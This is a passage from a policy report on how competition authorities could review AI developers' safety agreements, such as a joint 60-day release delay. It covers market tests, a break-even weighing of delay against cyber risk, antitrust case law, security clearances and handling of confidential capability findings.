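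AI models can do part of the checking, such as recalculating statistics, comparing a company's filing with its logs, and reading more transcripts than any human team could. Anthropic included a review by Claude in its own risk assessment. Models are less suited to designing the tests, judging by what METR's staff thought of the evaluations that models produced. A person who knows which transcripts should be there also needs to check the models' searches, as the missing fourth incident showed.

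## Economic skills for finding harm to competition

When AI developers agree to a delay, it can make the public safer and still seriously harm customers, or mainly help the companies that proposed it. To assess these effects, the agency needs an industrial economist, a specialist in how companies compete. The economist must first establish which products compete with one another and what each developer would have done without the agreement, because all later estimates depend on those answers.

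### Which products compete

Economists usually define a market with the hypothetical monopolist test. They take a group of products, imagine that a single company owns all of them, and ask whether it could increase its profit by raising their prices slightly, typically by 5%. If too many customers would leave, the group is too narrow, so the economists add the products those customers would switch to and repeat the test. The threshold depends on the profit on each sale. If the company keeps 60 cents of every dollar after the cost of serving the customer, a 5% increase becomes unprofitable when it loses more than 0.05/(0.05 + 0.60), or about 7.7%, of its sales.

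The economist needs to adjust the test for chatbots, which many people use without paying, and for an agreement that delays better products instead of raising prices. The economist can suppose that one company owns all four developers' models and holds back every new version for 60 days, and ask how many customers would leave. Students might hardly notice the wait. A software company might move to a better coding tool within a week, while a bank that spent months approving its supplier probably couldn't move at all. The same delay could harm competition in one market and barely affect another. An engineer would have to identify which outside models can do the same work.

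Market shares offer a quick first screen. Under guidelines from 2000, the two US agencies generally left a collaboration alone if the participants held no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* argue for restoring the 20% screen and adding one of 25% for joint research, as in the EU, on the grounds that companies with a small combined share can't keep prices up for long because their customers go elsewhere. Such a screen would help small developers who share test methods, but not the 60-day agreement, since four frontier developers almost certainly hold more than 25% of the market and the old screen never covered agreements that were illegal per se.

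Market shares are also a poor guide when the leader keeps changing. In March a White House economic official, Ryan Baasch, counted at least five frontier developers and described them as leapfrogging one another every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Baasch took this as a reason for the agencies to hold back. But a joint delay would suspend this competition, and if four of the five developers agreed to wait, only one could still release a better model. Whether that developer could win many customers in 60 days depends largely on its spare computing capacity.

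### What each developer would have done alone

An agreement to delay releases harms customers only through the days it adds to the time developers would have waited anyway. Suppose four developers agree to wait 60 days after their models pass an agreed score, and all four models pass on the same day. Without the agreement, the first developer would release immediately, the second would test for another 15 days, and the third would need 45 more days to finish its product. The fourth had already decided to wait 60 days. The agreement therefore adds 60, 45, 15 and 0 days, an average of 30. An economist who assumed 60 days for everyone would double the estimated harm. Developers are less likely to point out that the safety benefit shrinks for the same reason.

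To show that the agreement matters for safety, a developer has to argue, as Just Security does, that competition would have rushed it. But the more it would have hurried, the more the agreement harms its customers. Claiming that it would have waited anyway reduces the apparent harm but also removes much of the reason for an agreement. The economist can check either claim against release plans from before the talks began and against how long the developer waited to release earlier models.

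Companies also compete to develop new products, and an agreement can weaken their incentive to do so. Suppose a developer's current model earns $10 million a day and its next one would earn $12 million. Without rivals, releasing the new model is worth $2 million a day. If a rival is about to launch a model that would take $4 million a day from the old one, releasing is worth $6 million, because the old model would then earn only $6 million. If both companies promise to wait, the extra $4 million incentive disappears. A single 60-day delay may do little damage, but a developer that expects a delay every time has less reason to spend money on trying to launch first. Customers then lose models that nobody starts to build, and sales data won't show that loss.

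Cooperation can also increase innovation. A company that pays for research can't keep all the benefits, because rivals learn from its publications and hire away its staff. Companies working alone therefore tend to do too little research. The International Center for Law & Economics cites economic theory in which joint research leaves society better off for this reason. Research on blocking cyber misuse fits the theory well, because a developer bears the whole cost of a method that protects everyone. An economist would therefore assess a joint research programme separately from a joint delay, even if the developers put both in one contract.

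A European case shows how companies can harm innovation without fixing prices. Many diesel cars clean their exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. From 2009 to 2014, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. In *Case AT.40178* (2021), the European Commission's competition department explained that this could limit how much the cars cleaned their exhaust beyond what the law required. According to DieselNet, the decision was the first in an EU cartel case to be based solely on a restriction of technical development.

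The department saw no reason to pursue other cooperation among the same companies. They had written joint quality requirements for parts, but these were minimum requirements and each company remained free to set stricter ones. They had also agreed on a standard filler neck, which let drivers use any bottle or pump. The same distinction between minimum standards and limits applies to AI agreements. A shared minimum set of cyber tests leaves each developer free to test more, while a 60-day delay limits how fast developers can move. An economist should also look for limits on safety, such as a clause that stops one developer from advertising stronger safeguards than the others have.

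### Who gains and who loses

Customers lose from a delay, and developers outside the agreement probably gain. The effect on developers inside the agreement depends a lot on the threshold. This illustrative table shows when four developers would release their models under three possible thresholds, if any model that scores above the threshold must wait 60 days.

| Developer | Expected score | Planned release | Threshold 65 | Threshold 70 | Threshold 75 |
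|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 1 March | 30 April | 30 April | 30 April |
| B | 73 | 20 March | 19 May | 19 May | 20 March |
| C | 71 | 25 April | 24 June | 24 June | 25 April |
| D | 67 | 10 March | 9 May | 10 March | 10 March |

A threshold of 65 delays every developer equally and leaves the release order unchanged. At 70, developer D avoids the delay and has the only new model on the market for 51 days. At 75, developer A moves from first to last in the release order.

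The table alone doesn't prove that anyone acted in bad faith. If engineers find that models start to break into well-defended networks at a score of about 70, D's advantage is a side effect of a sensible rule. If ability rises smoothly from 60 to 80, the economist should find out who proposed 70 and whether they had seen the expected scores. Developer C is also worth watching, because its expected score is 71 and it could escape the rule by testing a little less thoroughly. The choice of measure can also favour some companies. For example, a limit on perplexity would restrain developers that rely on pretraining more than those that rely on reinforcement learning.

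A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if it raises rivals' costs more, an effect economists call "raising rivals' costs". Suppose an agreement requires a $20 million test programme for every new model. A developer with 100 million customers pays 20 cents per customer, while one with a million customers pays $20. The large developer may sincerely believe in the tests and still welcome their effect on the small one. The economist can estimate each developer's cost per customer, and an engineer can judge whether a $2 million programme would find the same dangers.

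Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A reviewer can test that suspicion for each agreement. The suspicion looks stronger when the companies that wrote the terms gain the most from them and no engineer can explain why those terms were necessary.

### Spillover into prices and release plans

To run a joint delay, developers must at least tell each other that a model has crossed the threshold and when the 60 days began. Rivals can then work out its release date. If a company knows that no better model will appear before 30 April, for example, it has less reason to cut its prices before then. An independent auditor could tell each developer only whether its own model has to wait, although rivals may still guess that a model has been delayed if it doesn't appear when expected.

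Developers could also deliberately link safety agreements to prices. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives the example of two developers that agree on a minimum price for their safest models, or promise not to undercut each other so that both can afford safety research. Either deal could be illegal per se.

The reviewer has to know which facts are sensitive in this industry. The US government's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, centered on private data about signed leases, discounts, renewals and expected occupancy, not on advertised rents, which anyone could look up. For AI developers, the closest equivalents are probably discounts for large customers, contract renewal dates and forecasts of spare computing capacity. A safety team might mention those forecasts in passing, since spare capacity affects how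 many tests the team can run.

After an agreement starts, economists can look for an effect on prices by comparing members with outsiders. If members' prices fell by 4% over 60 days and outsiders' prices fell by 10%, the difference of 6 percentage points is a first estimate of the effect. This estimate could be too low if outsiders also competed less hard because their rivals had slowed down, or too high if members' costs rose for an unrelated reason. Four companies over two months provide very little data, so internal messages about pricing may be better evidence than the statistics.

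The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, wants the agencies to promise not to challenge genuine cooperation on AI safety. It adopts exclusions proposed by Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, for bare agreements on price or output, restraints unrelated to the project, access rules that shut out others without a technical reason, and unnecessary exchanges of sensitive information. The 60-day agreement might fall under the first exclusion, so even supporters of a lenient approach may not want it to cover a joint delay.

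### Milder ways to get the same safety

Before accepting a restraint, the economist and the engineers should look for a milder one. For the 60-day agreement, the obvious candidate is early access for trusted defenders. Anthropic did this in April with Project Glasswing, which let Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others use a preview of its Mythos model for defensive security work. Developers could also release a model on time but block its most dangerous cyber abilities for users who haven't verified their identity, or end the wait as soon as software makers fix the flaws the model found.

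None of these is automatically better. Engineers have to judge whether the blocks would hold, and early access helps only the defenders who get it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that some antitrust experts think the Glasswing coalition itself risks violating Section 1. An economist would want to know how the developer chose the defenders, and whether companies left off the list compete with those on it.

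European law requires this search. Article 101(3) of the EU treaty allows an agreement that promotes technical progress only if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and substantial competition remains. The companies have to prove each of these points. British law has a similar rule.

### Weighing the delay against the danger

An economist can combine the cost of a delay with the engineers' estimate of the danger in a break-even calculation. Let *v* be the value that the new models would give users each day, over and above the models they already have. Let *T* be the number of extra days they wait and *H* the cost of a serious cyber-attack. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of such an attack by

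$$\Delta p = \frac{v \times T}{H}$$

Suppose the new models are worth $20 million a day to users. A 60-day delay then costs them $1.2 billion. If a serious attack would do $100 billion of harm, the delay must cut its probability by 1.2 percentage points to break even, for example from 5% to 3.8%. These figures and the ranges below are illustrative.

| Input | Starting value | Possible range | Who estimates it | Break-even cut if only this input changes |
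|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to users per day | $20 million | $5 million to $80 million | Economists | 0.3 to 4.8 points |
| Extra days of waiting | 60 | 30 to 60 | Economists, with engineers on whether each model was ready | 0.6 to 1.2 points |
| Harm from a serious attack | $100 billion | $20 billion to $1 trillion | Cyber specialists and economists | 6 to 0.12 points |

The engineers then have to estimate the hardest figure, which is how much the delay would lower the chance of an attack. The delay could instead raise that chance, since it might give foreign developers time to catch up.

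Economists can reasonably estimate the value of a release to users from how many customers upgraded after earlier launches, what they paid and how much more they used the product. Revenue alone would understate this value, because many customers would have paid more than the price. Companies' internal plans can help narrow the estimate of how many days an agreement delays a release. The harm from an attack is much less certain because there are few comparable events. Across the extreme estimates of daily value and harm, the cut in the probability of an attack needed to justify a 60-day delay runs from 0.03 to 24 percentage points, an 800-fold range.

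A calculation this uncertain will seldom settle a case, but it shows what someone has to believe to support the delay. No combination in that range justifies the delay if the engineers think it would cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, but most do if they think it would cut the risk by 5 points. The calculation also shows which input needs more work. Here that is almost never the daily value, which economists are best at estimating.

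It can also reveal two mistakes. The first is counting the cost of the delay only once. If the delay pushes back every later model by 60 days, users lose again with each generation. The second is comparing the delay only with doing nothing. Suppose the full delay costs $1.2 billion and cuts the risk by 1.5 points, while early access for defenders costs $0.2 billion and cuts it by 1.2 points. The full delay passes the break-even test on its own, but compared with early access, it costs another $1 billion to cut the risk by a further 0.3 points, which is worth only $300 million.

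Neither current law nor the bill in Congress calls for this balancing. Under the Senate's July text, a delay that cost customers $50 billion and made them very slightly safer would be allowed if the companies proved their good faith and exclusive purpose.

### The Professional Engineers ruling

Without an exemption, the law does not weigh an agreement's safety benefits against its harm to competition. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited its 69,000 members from competing on price for new work. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation and could negotiate the fee only afterwards. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

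The government sued in 1972. The society replied that price competition was dangerous, because an engineer who bids low has to spend less time on the design, and bad designs can kill people. The trial judge rejected this defence without deciding whether low bids had ever led to unsafe buildings. The question on appeal was whether the judge should have looked at the evidence first.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the evidence made no difference. Under the rule of reason, a court decides whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and it may not decide whether competition is good for the public. Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court pointed out that badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to "a repeal of the statute".

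The ruling left some room for safety. A buyer or seller acting alone may put safety ahead of price. Courts have upheld limits on how companies market a hazardous product, as long as the limits support a genuine safety purpose and don't harm competition. Two U.S. Supreme Court justices thought the case did not require deciding whether other benefits could ever count in the professions. But the Court was similarly firm in *NCAA v. Alston* in 2021, when it told the college sports association to take its request for special treatment to Congress.

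Developers could argue that safety is part of quality, since customers may want a safer model and better quality is a benefit to competition. That argument suits a chatbot that gives its own users bad medical advice. It works less well for the 60-day agreement, because many victims of a cyber-attack would be hospitals and companies that never bought the model. Under existing law, then, the $1.2 billion counts against the agreement, but most of the reduction in risk doesn't count in its favour. The agencies can still consider the danger informally when they decide whether to sue, but private plaintiffs don't have to.

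### Is the balancing beyond the agencies?

One specialist in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey said that weighing safety against competition was outside the agencies' remit and expertise, partly because the *Professional Engineers* ruling arguably forbids it. The specialist had the same concern about the claim that existing law can handle safety cooperation without an exemption, if that means letting companies suppress competition as far as safety requires.

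Congress can change the remit. The U.S. Supreme Court described the policy of competition as "subject to exceptions defined by statute", and listed several that Congress had made, including ones for farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers. If Congress made an exemption for AI safety, limiting it to a closed list of AI dangers would make it harder to extend to other social goals, and an end date would reduce the risk of leaving it in force after it was outdated.

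An agency can hire much of the expertise it needs. Competition economists already forecast how mergers will affect prices, and engineers can be recruited for the technical half. But economists improve merger forecasts by checking old ones against what happened. There is no similar record for a cyber-attack that has never occurred, and a larger staff won't create one. Experts also can't determine how much lost competition a given reduction in risk is worth when subscribers are harmed by the lost competition and other people get the protection. Congress would have to make that political choice in the statute, for example by requiring clear evidence of a benefit or by capping the length of a delay.

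The objection is therefore right about the agencies as they are now but weaker as a prediction. Another contributor to the survey favoured guidance through a business review letter but wished for more confidence that "today's antitrust agencies would perform better", a doubt that hiring may not resolve.

### How past misuse came to light

Companies have used safety standards against competitors, and the cases show what a reviewer should look for. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* concerned the tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings. Nearly all of it was steel until a competitor began to sell plastic tubing in 1980. The competitor asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic in its electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. There was a scientific basis for concern that the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a fire.

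According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1988 opinion, the steel companies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical documents, and none spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

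The jury found that Allied Tube had acted at least partly out of a genuine belief that the plastic was unsafe. It still found that the company had harmed competition and had not used the least restrictive means of opposing the product, and it awarded $3.8 million before trebling. A fire scientist reviewing the dispute might have confirmed the danger but missed the scheme, which was evident from the membership lists, payments and voting instructions. Acting only partly out of a genuine belief about safety would probably not satisfy the exclusive-purpose test in the July bill.

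In *Hydrolevel*, two people used a letter to harm Hydrolevel, a small company with a new device for shutting off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller had long been the leading maker of such devices, according to Quimbee's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation*. Its vice president, named James, also served on a committee of the engineers' society that wrote the boiler code. Counsel told the U.S. Supreme Court that James and T. R. Hardin, an insurance executive, had dinner with other McDonnell & Miller officers and discussed how to get an answer from the society that would hurt Hydrolevel.

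James drafted the question, and Hardin, who chaired the relevant subcommittee, drafted the reply without consulting the whole subcommittee. The reply of April 1971 was that a fuel cutoff must operate immediately, and Hydrolevel's device had a time delay. The letter didn't describe the device as dangerous, but McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to suggest that the device was. Hydrolevel learned of the letter early in 1972. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. The letter looked like routine technical advice, so the useful evidence was who had written the question, who had answered it and what the sales staff did next.

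The European Commission learned about the European carmakers' cartel from Daimler, a member, which paid no fine while the other members paid €875 million (IAAF, *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition*, 2021). Competition agencies often learn about secret agreements through such confessions. This method may work less well under the July bill, because companies that believe an exemption protects them have little reason to confess.

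### What an economist would request

For the 60-day agreement, an economist would want each developer to provide:

- its release plans from before the talks began, and every later version, to establish what it would have done alone;
- the expected test scores of its unreleased models, with the date when each person in the negotiations saw them;
- drafts of the agreement, including thresholds, waiting periods and milder measures that the developers considered and dropped;
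- messages and meeting notes between the developers, and internal messages to the staff who set prices;
- internal forecasts of revenue and market share with and without the delay;
- daily figures on sign-ups, cancellations and use around earlier launches, to estimate what a new model is worth to customers;
- contract prices, discounts and renewal dates before and during the delay;
- forecasts of computing capacity, in case the developer could not have served a new model on time anyway;
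- payments to any auditor, standards body or expert who helped to choose the test.

The economist would also ask outside developers what the tests would cost them and how many new customers they could serve, and ask large customers which other models they would consider.

A notice under the July bill would include almost none of this. The Antitrust Division would have to demand the rest with its ordinary investigative powers. It could use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to pursue one, so its merger lawyers could not draw on it in another case. If the Division has time to get only one item, it should probably be the early release plans. The developers wrote these plans before they had a reason to impress a regulator, and the plans help answer the questions about the counterfactual, the threshold and the purpose.

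## Security clearances and access to classified evidence

Lawyers at the Antitrust Division can read the release plans they demand from a company for a case, but an official needs a security clearance to read an intelligence report on a Chinese AI laboratory. A clearance is the government's formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a given level. Getting one can take longer than the delay in the 60-day agreement, and many of the best machine-learning researchers in the United States don't qualify.

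### When a review needs classified evidence

Most questions about the 60-day agreement can be answered without classified evidence, because the developers hold the test results and launch plans, and customers can describe how the wait hurts them. The agency may need classified evidence to judge who else could release an equally capable model in the meantime. UK AISI's estimate of a gap of four to seven months covers only models that anyone can download. It omits models that a foreign laboratory keeps private and American models whose weights (the learned numbers that make them work) a spy has copied. Such a theft, which US intelligence might know about, could reduce the true gap to almost zero, and the agreement would then mainly keep a better model from defenders.

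Testing whether a model can help someone make weapons can require classified information. A tester grading a model's advice on making a nerve agent, for instance, has to know what works, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. IFP, a Washington think tank, expects the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), to build its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with partners such as the Energy Department.

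The government's own cyber tests may also be secret. An executive order in June called for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. Senator Ted Budd (2026) pointed out in a letter to the White House that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. In August the agency's deputy director described the NSA's key role in the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The best independent check on the four developers' scores could therefore be classified and unavailable to the reviewer.

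Many safety agreements need no classified evidence at all. A reviewer can use company documents and ordinary technical work to judge warnings about distillation, joint tests of models already on sale, a shared minimum set of tests or a limit on perplexity. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment from a company document. (Company secrets need protection too, but not a clearance.)

Even when developers agree to a joint delay, intelligence they never saw can't be evidence of their purpose. It matters mainly for the July bill's second ground for an injunction, that the conduct is likely to increase the covered risks overall. The reviewer can do the unclassified work first, then ask whether any classified information could change the result. If the delay looks worthwhile whether foreign developers are two months behind or twelve, the review doesn't have to wait for a clearance.

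### How a US clearance works

People can't apply for a clearance on their own initiative. The process usually runs like this:

1. An agency, or a company with classified work, sponsors someone for a job that requires access.
2. The applicant completes a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, on past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use.
3. Investigators check police, credit and other records and interview people who know the applicant. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test or a psychological examination.
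4. An adjudicator weighs the findings against government-wide guidelines and decides whether the person is eligible.
5. Automated record checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. This continuous vetting has largely replaced a fresh investigation every few years.
6. Whoever controls a particular secret still has to agree that the person needs it for the job, a condition known as need to know.

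The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress. For recruiters, the wait for a clearance is a bigger problem than the risk of refusal. In March a senior official in the defence department's appeals office put the share of favourable decisions at 98%, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

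Clearance levels reflect how much damage a leak could do. Secret is the middle level and Top Secret is the highest. Access to sensitive compartmented information, most of which is about intelligence sources and methods, requires a clearance and a separate approval for each compartment. A report that uses intercepted messages to describe a foreign laboratory would probably be in one of these compartments.

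The Energy Department runs its own clearance system for nuclear weapons data. Its Q clearance requires the same tier of investigation as Top Secret, and its lower L clearance the same tier as Secret. An intelligence officer with a Top Secret clearance would still need the department's approval to see weapon designs at one of its laboratories. The Atomic Energy Act treats such data as classified from the moment they exist, whoever produces them, so in principle a chatbot could produce classified data by working out a weapon design.

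### How long it takes

The official figures depend on which workers they include. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) covers employees, military personnel and contractors across the government. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, published the separate figures for defence contractors in September.

| Stage | Cases | Secret | Top Secret |
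|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, government-wide, January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days |
| Whole process, defence contractors, latest figures in September 2026 | All | 197 days | 243 days |
| Preliminary decision that lets someone start work, April to June 2026 | Those that agencies reported | 11 days | 24 days |

The government's targets for the whole process are 40 and 75 days. Its averages look much better than the contractors' partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) explains that they also include a very large number of military recruits. A machine-learning researcher with foreign co-authors and relatives abroad may well be in the slowest tenth. For contractors seeking Top Secret, the investigation takes 97 days on average and the adjudication another 126,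 so hiring more investigators would address less than half of the wait.

None of these numbers is very reliable. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness figures it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, noticed that two official reports gave 104 and 92 days for Secret clearances in the same quarter, with no mention of a revision. The intelligence agencies take even longer. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, applicants should expect to wait 9 to 12 months on average, and an existing clearance may not shorten the wait.

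If the Antitrust Division starts clearing a specialist on the day it receives notice of the 60-day agreement, and the clearance takes 148 days, the specialist could not read the intelligence until about three months after the delay had ended. If the clearance takes 243 days, the specialist could not read it until about six months after.

Agencies have two ways to bring in staff before a full investigation is finished. About 80% of new workers start on a preliminary determination, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), but this doesn't by itself let them read classified material. An interim clearance does, and officials can grant one after the early checks and withdraw it if the full investigation finds a problem. However, an interim Secret clearance doesn't cover nuclear weapons data or compartmented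 intelligence, which a reviewer would most likely need. The council's reports give no average wait for interim clearances.

### Rooms and computers

Cleared reviewers also need an accredited room where they can read the evidence, because compartmented intelligence has to stay in rooms with controlled entry, protection against eavesdropping and no personal phones. At the March meeting, industry representatives complained that accrediting a facility took 12 to 18 months, which they blamed on a backlog at a single accrediting organisation. Authorising a contractor's classified computer system took 64 days on average.

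Reading a classified report requires only a desk in a secure room, and the Justice Department already has such rooms for its national-security lawyers. Testing a model is much harder. Either the developer hands over a copy of its most valuable product to run on classified computers, or the testers use the developer's machines and leave out their classified questions, which are the best part of the test. A frontier model also needs far more computing hardware than an ordinary secure office has. Congress has set up a pilot in which small contractors and universities share a provider's classified systems instead of building their own. A competition agency could ask for something similar, but it would do better to leave these tests to an agency that already has the hardware.

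### Vetting in Britain

The UK has similar clearance levels. A Counter-Terrorist Check covers people who work close to sensitive sites or material. A Security Check allows regular access to Secret material and occasional supervised access to Top Secret material. Developed Vetting allows regular access to Top Secret material, and adds a long personal interview and a closer look at the applicant's finances.

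British vetting depends more on residence than on citizenship. Applicants generally need about five years in the country for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, although some posts are open only to British nationals. UK AISI has advertised technical jobs that require only a baseline identity and criminal-record check, with a strong preference for people who could pass the Counter-Terrorist Check. It can therefore employ foreign researchers on most of its work but keep them off the secret parts. The European Commission has no vetting service of its own and relies on member states to clear its staff.

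### What this does to hiring

American rules limit ordinary clearances to US citizens, including naturalised ones. An agency with a compelling reason can give a foreign specialist limited access for a particular project. That access covers only material that the government would release to the specialist's own country, so a Chinese citizen would get nothing useful about Chinese laboratories.

The citizenship requirement for clearances excludes a large part of the field. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, since some researchers from abroad have become Americans and others could. But an agency that recruits only people who can be cleared is choosing from perhaps half of the best candidates. Most permanent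 federal jobs already require citizenship, so the clearance requirement mainly shrinks the pool of outside experts and contractors.

Agencies also lose candidates to long clearance waits. In September, the US cyber defence agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance while it tried to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The Performance Accountability Council concedes that many qualified people have given up on government work rather than go through vetting. Engineers with offers from frontier AI developers have an especially good reason to do the same.

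An agency should require the ability to obtain a clearance for very few jobs. If it demands Top Secret clearance for every technical post because one question in ten touches on intelligence, it will have weaker staff to work on the rest.

### Ways to manage with few clearances

The simplest remedy is to clear perhaps three people: a machine-learning specialist, a lawyer and the official who signs the decision. The agency has to clear them before any notice arrives and pay for their time even in months with little to review. It also depends on them. If the only cleared machine-learning specialist misreads a report, no colleague can catch the mistake, so it is much better to clear two.

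The agency could also clear outside experts in advance, so that it could call on a virologist for one case and a network-security expert for another. Each expert needs a sponsor and a continuing reason for access, and stays under continuous vetting. An unresolved alert can delay a cleared person's move to a new programme, and officials have no clear deadline for resolving one. Borrowing someone already cleared can be quicker. Transfers within the Department of War (formerly Defense) take about two days, but the council has no reliable figure yet for moves between departments.

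An unclassified summary costs the least. An intelligence agency might write that at least one foreign developer could probably match the delayed models within three months, and state how confident it is. Everyone on the team could use that sentence in the break-even calculation, but they couldn't tell whether it rested on a stolen document or a guess. The intelligence agency may also have its own interest in the answer. The NSA, for example, looks for software flaws to exploit as well as to repair, so a delay that keeps a flaw-finding model off the market could suit it for reasons unrelated to public safety.

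The remaining option is to put a narrow technical question to an agency that already has the clearances, the rooms and the experts. The wording matters a great deal. "Is this agreement good for national security?" invites a political answer and hands over the decision. Better questions would be:

- On 1 March, did any developer in China have a model, its own or stolen, that would pass the agreed cyber score?
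- Does the delayed model help a competent team past a step in weapon-making that the open literature does not explain?
- Would an additional 60 days change either answer?

The reviewing agency needs a machine-learning specialist to draft these questions, but the specialist needs no clearance. IFP notes that federal agencies can buy evaluation work from the Commerce Department's testing centre under the Economy Act, and the Antitrust Division could pay an Energy Department laboratory in the same way. American competition agencies already use a similar arrangement for mergers between weapons makers, in which the Pentagon gives its view of the military effects and the competition agency decides whether to sue. For the 60-day agreement, a few narrow questions and one or two cleared people to examine the answers would probably be enough. The weak point is timing, because the July bill does not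 require an intelligence agency to reply within the 60 days.

### Decisions that outsiders can't test

Suppose the Attorney General asks a court to stop the agreement because intelligence shows that a foreign laboratory has caught up. The developers would want to challenge that evidence, but few of their lawyers could see it. If the government instead leaves the agreement alone for secret reasons, few lawyers for the rivals and customers harmed by the agreement could see those reasons either.

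Reviews of foreign investment have dealt with classified evidence for years. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, can advise the President to block a purchase. The Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to give the committee an analysis of the threat, but leaves the judgement about the purchase to others.

In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. Ralls sued, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it before the order. The court did not give Ralls a right to see the classified evidence.

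Judges can read classified evidence in private, without showing it to the other side, but they are often reluctant to depend on it. When TikTok challenged the law that forced its Chinese owner to sell or shut down its American business, the government filed classified evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 on the public record alone, and Justice Gorsuch wrote separately to welcome that choice. The government would be wise to include enough public evidence in any case against a safety agreement to win without the classified evidence.

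Classified evidence is harder to handle in private lawsuits. Under the July bill, the developers have to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose. If they delayed a model because of a classified briefing, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege and keep the briefing out of court. Judges have sometimes dismissed cases when the privilege deprived a defendant of a valid defence. If that happened here, the subscribers suing would lose without learning why. If the judge let the case continue, the developers might lose because they couldn't present evidence that the government knows exists.

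Other procedures give the excluded side some help. In American criminal trials, a judge can replace a secret document with an unclassified summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. Judges in the Guantánamo detention cases let cleared private lawyers read secret evidence. Britain's Attorney General can appoint a special advocate for secret hearings in the High Court in London. This cleared lawyer argues for the excluded party but generally can't discuss the secret material with that party. In the *Kadi* case in 2013, the EU's Court of Justice held that if an authority keeps evidence from the judges, the judges must decide using only the evidence they have.

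All these procedures assume that a case reaches a court, but informal pressure may never lead to one. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA was trying to slow AI amid alarm about encryption, and compared its efforts to a secret regulatory regime. CBS News (2026) reported in September that the White House still hadn't released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finalised in August, and the NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part.

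Secrecy about government requests is risky for developers as well as for their critics. If officials privately ask two rivals to slow the same research, an outsider sees only two competitors slowing down together. The request doesn't make an agreement between them legal. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no antitrust immunity even though officials had known of their price scheme and tacitly approved it.

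A reviewing agency can at least make its decisions easier for others to check. It can publish unclassified reasons that are enough to justify the decision, and say so if they aren't. It can put the classified reasoning in an annex for its inspector general and the intelligence committees in Congress. The annex should include dated predictions, such as the month by which a foreign laboratory would match the delayed model, so that cleared auditors can later compare them with what happened.

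## Protecting confidential findings about model capabilities

Even without a classified annex, the file on the 60-day agreement would contain confidential information from the four developers, including test scores for unreleased models, launch plans and descriptions of attacks that worked. An agency that leaks these can damage a company, help competitors coordinate or help a criminal. Developers who expect leaks will also submit only what the law requires, which would be very little under the bill in Congress.

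### One finding, three kinds of secret

A capability finding is a result showing what a model can do. Suppose Developer A reports that its next model, due on 1 March, broke into a copy of a hospital network in 12 of 40 attempts with a new planning tool, up from 1 of 40 without it. The model got in through a previously unknown flaw in a common remote-access program.

The finding contains a trade secret (the tool), competitively sensitive information (the launch date and the strength of the model), and information that could help an attacker (the flaw). Each must be kept from different people and for a different length of time.

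| Part of the finding | Who must not see it | Who needs it | When the secret expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the planning tool | The public and rival companies | The agency's elicitation specialist | When rivals work it out, perhaps in months |
| Success rate and launch date | Rival companies, and agency staff on other cases about them | The agency's economist | Mostly at launch |
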